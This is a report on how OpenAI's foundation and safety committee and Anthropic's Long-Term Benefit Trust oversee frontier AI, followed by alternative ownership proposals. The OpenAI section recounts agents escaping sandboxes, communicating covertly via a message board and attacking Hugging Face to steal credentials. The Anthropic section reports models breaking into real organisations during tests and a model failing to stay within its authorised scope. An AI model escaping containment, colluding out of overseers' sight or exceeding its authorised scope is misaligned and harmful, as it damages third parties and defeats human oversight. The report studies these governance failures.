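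The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend all the board's meetings as an observer and must receive the same information as its directors, plus anything else the company shares with them about safety. This partly solves the problem of trustees hearing about dangers too late, as long as the company's directors know about those dangers themselves.

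The attorneys general do a job like that of a purpose trust's enforcer, but OpenAI does not choose them. California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The notice period gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but it does not give a veto.

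### What the nonprofit gave up

The outcome was much better for the nonprofit than OpenAI's first proposal, but much worse than what it had before. This table condenses Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | Only a minority stockholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
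| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI once it exists | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps it removed, but as a simplified example, suppose they had limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the business earned $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion from its 26% under the new ones. If the business earned $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the old terms and would receive $780 billion under the new ones. In this example, the new terms are better for the nonprofit up to total profits of about $1.35 trillion and worse beyond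 that. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

For catastrophic risk, the amount matters less than how it affects decision-makers. Every extra $100 billion in the company's value now adds about $26 billion to the Foundation's endowment. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presents this as a strength because commercial success will pay for more philanthropy. The warrant adds to this incentive by giving the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this prospect could bias the SSC towards speed. The worry is reasonable, but the restructuring did not create the incentive, since the old right to all profit above the caps also rewarded enormous success.

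The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI may turn out to be more important. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it. Now the nonprofit could block a sale only through its powers over safety and over the company's board. OpenAI's charter still commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The company must publish the charter and use its principles, but the commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

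### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its questions or requests for more data had held up a release in practice. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

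This is a real use of control, and it differs sharply from what happened in 2023. The directors can delay a model without confronting a popular chief executive or giving staff a reason to resign. A right to approve individual releases may therefore be more usable than the much broader power to dismiss the chief executive.

The absence of resistance is harder to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. The quoted testimony does not specify which models were delayed, when, why or for how long. Kolter's words would fit both a week's wait for missing test results and a three-month halt to the year's main product, but only the second would show that the SSC can prevail when a lot of money is at stake.

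### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running unreleased models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It ran them in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be closed off from the internet and from each other. Not For Private Gain has compiled a chronology of the failures.

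By 12 May, agents in separate sandboxes were communicating through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to an evaluation of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet.

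The agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that were communicating took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

OpenAI's staff decided to let the evaluation continue in June and to resume testing in July. It is not publicly known whether the SSC took part in these decisions or even knew of the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to say what the committee knew and did. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee the investigation into the incident.

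The agreements explicitly let the SSC halt a release, which is its strongest power, but the danger in this incident arose in models that had not been released. The SSC's general oversight does cover development, and its approval right applies to safety and security actions of any kind, so it could probably have demanded better sandboxes or a stop to the evaluation. But it would have needed to know what was going on, and observer seats at board meetings don't help with that if the engineers who see the warning signs don't recognise them.

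It is unclear whether the pursuit of profit caused these mistakes. Not For Private Gain says the evidence raises the question of whether the company considered only its mission. OpenAI uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. Competition is one possible reason, but haste or oversight would explain the omission equally well, and a nonprofit laboratory could have misread the same signals. The record so far fits Weiss's competence problem at least as well as his conflict problem, and changing who holds the votes would help much less with competence than with conflict.

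OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company has promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more spending on ways to intervene quickly.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed development several times after the attack. In August it paused some training and evaluation because its next flagship model, Astra, was approaching what OpenAI classes as a critical level of hacking ability. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest frontier training run on 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Late that month Reuters relayed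 a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

None of these accounts shows that the nonprofit made the decision. OpenAI says "we" made the September pause, without specifying whether the SSC, either board or the executives decided it. The SSC could have ordered GPT-6.1 Astra removed from the schedule, but managers can also cancel a launch themselves, and might do so because they expect the committee to refuse it.

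The pauses show that OpenAI will give up some commercial advantage for safety. They are weaker evidence for structural separation, because a profit-seeking board might have done the same. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had just broken into another company. Another escape could have ruined the sale. At this level of risk, as in the earlier example with $1 billion of assets, a company waits out of self-interest.

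The SSC is more likely to have made a decision about the release of Astra. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model such as Astra. OpenAI began rolling Astra out in early September. If the SSC used that power, it approved a model with critical hacking ability about seven weeks after the attack.

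It would also have lacked a ready standard for doing so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging when a model is safe enough, dates from April 2025. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI labelled Astra critical without having done this, and was improvising protections such as isolated testing and restricted network access. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. A committee can still make a sound judgement in this situation, but outsiders have no fixed rule to check it against.

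### The same people on both boards

By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. In the earlier example with 101 shares, the trustees could replace company directors who ignored a danger. At OpenAI, nine of the eleven people with that power would have to replace themselves, and the other two could not outvote them. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to keep mission and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance".

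The overlap between the boards matters less on safety questions than it seems, at least in law, because directors must consider only the mission on those questions, whichever board they are sitting on. They can still face conflicting loyalties in decisions that affect safety but aren't classed as safety questions, such as how fast to raise money or how much computing power to reserve for paying customers, and when deciding whether a question is about safety.

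Some directors have other financial ties to OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published a year after the agreements, lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain notes that both banks buy enough from OpenAI to feature on its website. The 2025 agreements require most directors on the company's board to be independent, but they let that board decide who is independent.

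In September 2026 the coalition also criticised the Foundation for having no known staff to oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people for its grants and general operations but still lacked a chief executive of its own, and the SSC consisted of part-time directors. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Having fewer specialists inside the company reduces the number of people who could alert the SSC.

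The Foundation has the means to fix this. Under the California memorandum, the company must supply the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore demand a team of its own engineers with access to test results. No public evidence shows that it has, which suggests the board doesn't use all its power.

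The coalition also complained that Kolter was the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

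*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may be a public relations move during an uproar over safety. Christiano nonetheless has the technical knowledge that outside controllers usually lack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asks outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, which is difficult while so little is known about what the SSC decides.

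### Courts, the annual report and a stock-market listing

When California agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). About a year later, the department's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about security incidents in early October, and on 16 November Bonta sued.

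Bonta alleges that the attack was a predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on this allegation. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could use against an ordinary company. But he named the Foundation as a defendant as well as the business. If a court held the Foundation responsible, its directors would have a concrete reason to supervise the company closely. Controllers without a financial stake often lack such a reason, although the Foundation does hold shares, which were worth close to $200 billion by September.

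Musk's lawsuit challenged the structure more directly. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by becoming a for-profit business, and he lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). A plaintiff can lose such a case for reasons unrelated to whether the mission is safe, so the result alone does not show that the new structure protects the mission. Kolter's testimony may be the most useful evidence from the case on the nonprofit's control.

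OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and whether it appeared on time is uncertain. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to explain how OpenAI defines a safety decision, when the SSC had used its powers, what staff the committee had and how the company told it about incidents. The answers would do more than any change in the voting rules to show whether the nonprofit is really in control.

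A stock market listing will probably put the next strain on the structure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and expects to go ahead in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). In December Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told staff that revenue would be the most important business metric and told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". Annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion since the end of September, about 20% below the company's internal goal.

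The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation keeps the shares, and only its own board can give them up. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both these rights and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing. The effect of a listing on employees is harder to predict. Those who have sold their shares would have less to lose from a cautious board than staff did in 2023. Those who still hold shares would see their value fall the same day if a safety decision were unpopular with investors.

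## Can Anthropic's trust hold power without a financial stake?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect most of Anthropic's board but has no claim on the company's profits. This formally separates control from profit more cleanly than OpenAI's structure, in which the foundation that appoints the board also owns 26% of the company. However, the trust's directors seem to have outnumbered the others for only a few weeks in the first ten months of 2026, and founders and staff who do profit can overrule the trust if they act together.

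### How the trust gets its power

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T stock, a new kind that only the trust can hold. This stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, and the number it could elect rose in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as an addition to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The trust can choose directors who will use the freedom this status gives them.

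The structure became more complicated when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
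| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. General stockholder votes fill the other three seats, so the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, decide who gets them. Before the listing, common stockholders filled two of those seats, electing chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred stock filled the third, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Outside investors therefore lost the one seat they could fill themselves.

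Anthropic intends the trust to have five members, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined, Anthropic explained that the members consult it about the choice. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

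By October 2026 the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops infers by elimination that it was the trust.

The trust's fourth seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and loops found on 7 October that the trust had still not replaced him. Narasimhan had joined only in April, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed him, so it seems that four directors chosen by the trust sat together for a few weeks at most. After Kreps left, the board had three trust directors and three others, and Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on dismissing him would presumably count as a conflict, but a tied motion would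 fail anyway.

The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by choosing another director. They may have been looking hard for a good one, but they left the seat empty for five months, as one would expect of controllers who gain nothing by acting.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so they act by choosing directors and giving advice. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), describes the trust as more powerful, able to block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through its directors.

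Before the listing, the company also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors, or replace them, before a deal goes through. Neither example covers releasing a model to customers or changing safety policy, the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

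### Who can overrule the trustees

Critics have worried about the trust's escape clause from early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. It added that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter does not contain such a clause. The version in force in October 2026, which loops read, allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the separate trust agreement.

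The trust agreement also determines who can sue careless trustees. It gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Both are more likely to sue trustees for neglecting investors than for neglecting the public. OpenAI, by contrast, has to answer to two attorneys general it did not choose.

Anthropic has sometimes called the trust an experiment, which is a reasonable argument for having an escape clause. The trustees choose their own successors, so without such a clause a careless or captured group could control the board indefinitely. But the argument is stronger if the people who can use the clause do not gain financially from using it.

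Since the listing, that power has belonged to insiders. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, reports that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through their Class E stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up some of their financial interest, but only roughly. If votes follow the number of shares pledged, someone with a million shares who pledges 20% of them gets twice as many votes as someone with 100,000 who pledges them all, and the first person still holds 800,000 shares.

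In 2023, OpenAI staff without votes forced the board to reinstate the chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff have a formal procedure for doing something similar. If the directors chosen by the trustees dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the company sided with him, the founders and employees could overrule the trust without resigning. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone who did leave for a rival would forfeit their Class E stock. The trust is therefore least secure in a dispute with popular founders, which is also the most likely reason for it to use its strongest power. It is more secure on narrower questions, such as whether to delay one model by three months, because many employees may share its concerns.

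Each founder who remains in the Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can commit all 50.1%. According to Popular AI, if no majority forms, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Public investors, who normally cannot win a vote, could then decide the outcome. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of Class A votes are in favour, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes.

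For three years outsiders could not read the terms of the trust, and the Wall Street Journal was still complaining about this on 22 October 2026. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits also includes a stockholders' agreement, but not the Voting Agreement. The trust is apparently a party to the Voting Agreement, and loops thought this agreement might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The trust did not have to make any public filings before the listing, so outsiders know little about what its members discuss or advise.

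### The 2026 policy rewrite

The trust had an obvious occasion to act in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. This policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the safeguards Anthropic must have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

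Earlier versions of the policy called for the board to consult the trust before approving changes. It is unclear what the trustees advised in February or whether any of them objected. Consultation alone would not have let the trustees block a change, and the trust's directors apparently could not have outvoted the others because Narasimhan had not yet joined the board.

Trustees who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe might well have supported the change, because the new policy follows the logic of the competition objection. But trustees who mainly feared that Anthropic would lose control of its own model had good reason to object, no matter how close its competitors were.

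So the rewrite does not show that the trust gave in to commercial pressure, but it does show how little a safety policy binds a company that can change it. Anthropic could have required the trust's consent for the change, but did not.

### Breaches and pauses

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that it had misconfigured. The problem went back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's IPO prospectus cites the incidents as an example of the dangers of autonomous AI, according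 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic's accounts of these decisions leave the trust's role unclear. The trust's directors did not have a majority at the time, and managers could have ordered the pauses without consulting anyone. Managers also had a commercial reason to do so, because Anthropic had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents, and another break-in could have upset the sale. OpenAI's pauses are hard to interpret for the same reason, although Zico Kolter testified under oath that its safety committee formally asked for two delays. There is no comparable evidence on the public record for Anthropic's trust.

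The trustees depend on Anthropic for their information, so they can't know of a break-in that the company's own staff have not noticed. It is unclear whether the trustees have their own technical staff or a right to see test results before managers summarise them.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

thezvi writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments bear this out. Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke made their names in health, national security, law and economics, and none of the three directors they had in October came from AI research. OpenAI's safety committee includes Kolter and Paul Christiano, who could question an engineer's test results in detail. Anthropic's trustees would probably have to rely on experts, many of whom work for the company and own its stock.

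They do have other relevant experience. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has often had to decide whether a product was safe enough to sell when delay was expensive. He and Liddell are the members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Having only trust-appointed directors on that committee is a strength, but press accounts of the filing do not make clear whether the committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's can.

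Trustees choose their own successors, which may keep the membership much as it is. Self-selection stops investors from packing the trust, and it is hard to think of a better selector, because stockholders have a financial interest and a government might want the models for its own purposes. But people tend to choose successors who resemble them, and Anthropic's right to be consulted gives managers a chance to discourage a candidate they expect to be difficult. One-year terms could make this worse, because a trustee who often disagrees with the others needs their votes again within a year.

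### What the listing changes

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. No discount was obvious. The offer price of $83 was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the first trade was at $111.50. Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares that cannot outvote the founders, so a developer as sought-after as Anthropic can evidently raise a great deal of money without giving up control.

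The high price may also mean that investors don't expect the trust to cost them much. They would presumably have paid less if they had thought the trustees were likely to hold back a profitable model for a year. thezvi thinks the prospectus encourages this view by playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The listing makes it harder for outsiders to take control. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders. Anthropic can keep raising money by selling new shares without diluting the founders' votes.

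The L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that stockholders must simply have faith that seven founders will always do the right thing. The trust is meant to address this because it can elect a majority of the board without the founders' agreement. But if founders and staff can together overrule the trust, it limits the founders only while enough employees would side with it.

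The share price is a new source of pressure. A safety decision that lowered it by 10% from the offer price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. Because of their pledge to charity, only about $400 million of that would be a personal loss, and the rest would fall on causes they presumably care about. The Tech Portal reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most other holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Anyone waiting to sell has an extra reason to dislike news that could lower the price.

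Anthropic has separated some of its charitable wealth from voting power. In October it announced a plan to put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund for donations and other support for its mission. According to thezvi, the fund will hold non-voting stock. At OpenAI, by contrast, one foundation has both the endowment and the power to appoint directors. But Anthropic has not separated wealth from votes in every case. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

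Anthropic warns in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Insurance would therefore do little to correct the incentive that limited liability gives stockholders to accept too much risk.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. This goes further than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, which makes pausing depend on the company's lead over its rivals. It is also hard to reconcile with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. thezvi adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

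Being listed does make the trust easier to watch. A listed American company must promptly report when a director joins or leaves, so everyone would see another long vacancy. But because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's voting power has thus made it easier for an executive to help choose directors, although the trust still has the final say over its own four seats.

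The trust may become much stronger once most of the founders leave. If fewer than three of the seven remain in the Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. The Class F and Class E stock then disappears, and the founders and employees lose the special votes that let them overrule the trust. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But thezvi expects the founders' departure to come well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the singularity, when AI advances faster than people can follow. If that is right, the founders will still be able to overrule the trust when Anthropic makes its most dangerous decisions.

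## What other ownership arrangements have been proposed?

Founders and staff can overrule Anthropic's trust, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. Other proposals would change how the controllers are chosen, redirect the profits, spread the shares more widely, or keep ownership as it is and strengthen outside oversight. The table compares them by who decides whether to train or release a dangerous model, who profits from it, and who can change the rules. As of December 2026, no frontier developer or government appeared to have adopted any of them in full.

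| Proposal | Who decides | Who profits | Who can change the rules | Nearest thing in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share held by a purpose trust | Directors, subject to the trust's veto | Shareholders | Shareholders, if the trust agrees | OpenAI's Class N stock |
| Windfall Clause | Directors | Shareholders, then increasingly the public | The parties to the contract | OpenAI's former profit cap |
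| Foundation ownership | The foundation's board | The foundation and other investors | The foundation's board, within its charter | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Public or multinational project | Governments | Governments | The same governments | None |
| Open global investment | Shareholders and the host government | Shareholders, and the public through taxes | Shareholders and lawmakers | Anthropic's stock-market listing |
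| Industry-funded regulator | Directors, subject to the regulator | Shareholders | Lawmakers and the supervising agency | A voluntary accord |

### A golden share and a public lottery

A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. The British government kept such shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, mainly to block takeovers. An AI developer could issue one to a purpose trust. The share would carry no claim on profit, but it would let the trust veto decisions such as very large training runs, the release of a model that has failed outside tests, and the sale of the company. The directors would decide everything else.

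Like the OpenAI safety committee's power to delay a model, these vetoes are narrower than a right to elect directors but may be easier to use. A veto can't force a company to hire more testers, though the trustees could withhold consent until it did. The charter would also have to specify what happens if the trustees don't reply. If a plan goes ahead after 30 days without a reply, inattentive trustees will approve everything by default. Treating silence as refusal would give the company a reason to send them the evidence quickly.

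Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which may lead them to pick people like themselves. Choosing governors by lottery would avoid this and would prevent founders and sitting governors from appointing allies. The organisers could write to thousands of randomly chosen adults, ask who is willing to serve, exclude anyone with a large stake in an AI company, and draw 15 governors who roughly match the population in age, region and education.

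Choosing governors by lottery protects against a biased selector, but not against a public inclined to approve whatever management proposes. Enlarging the panel helps only if such people are a minority of those in the draw. If they made up 30% of the draw, they would form a majority on about 16% of five-person panels but only 5% of 15-person panels. If they made up 60%, a larger panel would make such a majority more likely.

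Governors drawn by lot would also know little about AI. They would depend on their staff, so whoever hired the staff would have much of the power. One remedy is for the panel to interview specialists and appoint them as trustees instead of judging the models itself.

Alternatively, the public could elect the governors. Elections would give them more legitimacy and let voters remove them, but few voters would follow their work, and a developer with billions in cash could spend heavily on friendly candidates. Voters in one country might also care more about beating a foreign rival than about a risk that falls on everyone.

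Under Delaware law, shareholders generally can't take away the special powers of a class of shares unless the holders of that class agree. But a merger can sometimes remove those powers if the charter doesn't explicitly cover mergers. Special shares also can't stop researchers from leaving to build the same model elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Some smaller companies already use a version of this structure. In 2018 Ecosia, a Berlin search engine company, gave a foundation a veto over its sale. OpenAI's Class N stock includes similar vetoes over a sale or a change of mission, but the foundation directors who hold them are not chosen by lottery or public election.

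### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would redirect some of a developer's profits without changing who holds the votes. The developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely, but a company already earning them would be much more reluctant to sign.

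In this invented example, the world produces $120 trillion a year, the schedule's thresholds are 0.1% and 1% of world output, and the company makes a profit of $2 trillion.

| Part of the annual profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 10% | $108 billion |
| Above $1.2 trillion | 40% | $320 billion |
| Total | | $428 billion |

The company would give away about 21% of its profit. Anthropic would owe nothing, because even its revenue is below the first threshold.

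The clause would do much more to share wealth than to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example, early release earned a developer $100 million against an expected loss of $10 million. Even at the 40% rate, the developer would keep $60 million and still release early. The rate would have to exceed 90% to make early release unprofitable.

The clause might slow a race a little, because a rival loses less by coming second if the winner shares the proceeds. But the rival's investors would benefit only as members of the public, so they would still much rather win.

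Enforcement is also a problem. A company with that much profit could move some of it to an affiliate outside the contract, or might be too powerful for a court to discipline. The recipient would need to be independent of the company, because friendly directors at a charity the company had set up could agree to waive the debt. No frontier developer has publicly signed such a clause, though OpenAI's former profit cap came closest.

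### Foundation ownership

In foundation ownership, a charitable or purpose-driven foundation holds enough votes to control a company for the long term. This is common in Denmark, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but roughly three-quarters of the votes. Outsiders can buy the other shares, so the company can raise money while the foundation keeps control. A public authority must approve changes to a Danish foundation's charter.

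OpenAI already has much of this structure, including the financial stake that gives its foundation a reason to favour growth. Bosch, the German engineering company, avoids this problem by splitting shares and votes between two bodies. A charitable foundation has about 94% of the shares but no votes, so it cannot demand large profits even if it hopes for them. A separate trust company has about 93% of the votes and almost no claim on dividends.

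If OpenAI copied Bosch, it would move the foundation's 26% stake to a charity with no votes and leave the Class N shares with a body concerned only with the mission. An extra $100 billion in the company's value would then add nothing to the controllers' endowment. But the controllers would need a guaranteed budget from elsewhere, and they could still be too friendly with management. Bosch's trust company, for example, includes former Bosch executives. The legal form of foundation-owned companies also doesn't settle whether they are safer.

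### A public or multinational project

Governments could remove private shareholders by building frontier AI themselves. Bostrom (2025) compares three versions of this approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. They are named after the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; CERN, the European physics laboratory; and Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network.

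A national project would not have to satisfy investors, but the government would still have a motive to hurry if it feared a rival state. The project could also be very secret. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A formally democratic project might therefore leave the main decisions to a few officials. If those officials could also change the project's rules, nobody outside the government could stop them.

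A shared project like CERN would give other countries a say and might reduce racing between them. It would be slower to set up, and Bostrom doubts that it could keep dangerous models secret with an international staff. Intelsat is a more businesslike precedent. Its members invested money, earned a return, and had votes in proportion to their investment and use of the network, although one chamber gave each country a single vote. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost influence.

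None of these projects would eliminate competition by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat with their own satellite system, Intersputnik. A multinational AI project would need an agreement by its members to ban rival projects at home, and Bostrom sees little political will for one. In 2025 he knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international organisation. American policy in late 2026 still relied on voluntary promises from private companies.

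### Bostrom's case for selling shares to everyone

Bostrom prefers what he calls open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules and investors around the world could own them. Most other ownership proposals try to separate votes from profits, but he wants as many people as possible to buy both. He thinks the industry already roughly fits this model, so his proposal is partly an argument against nationalising it.

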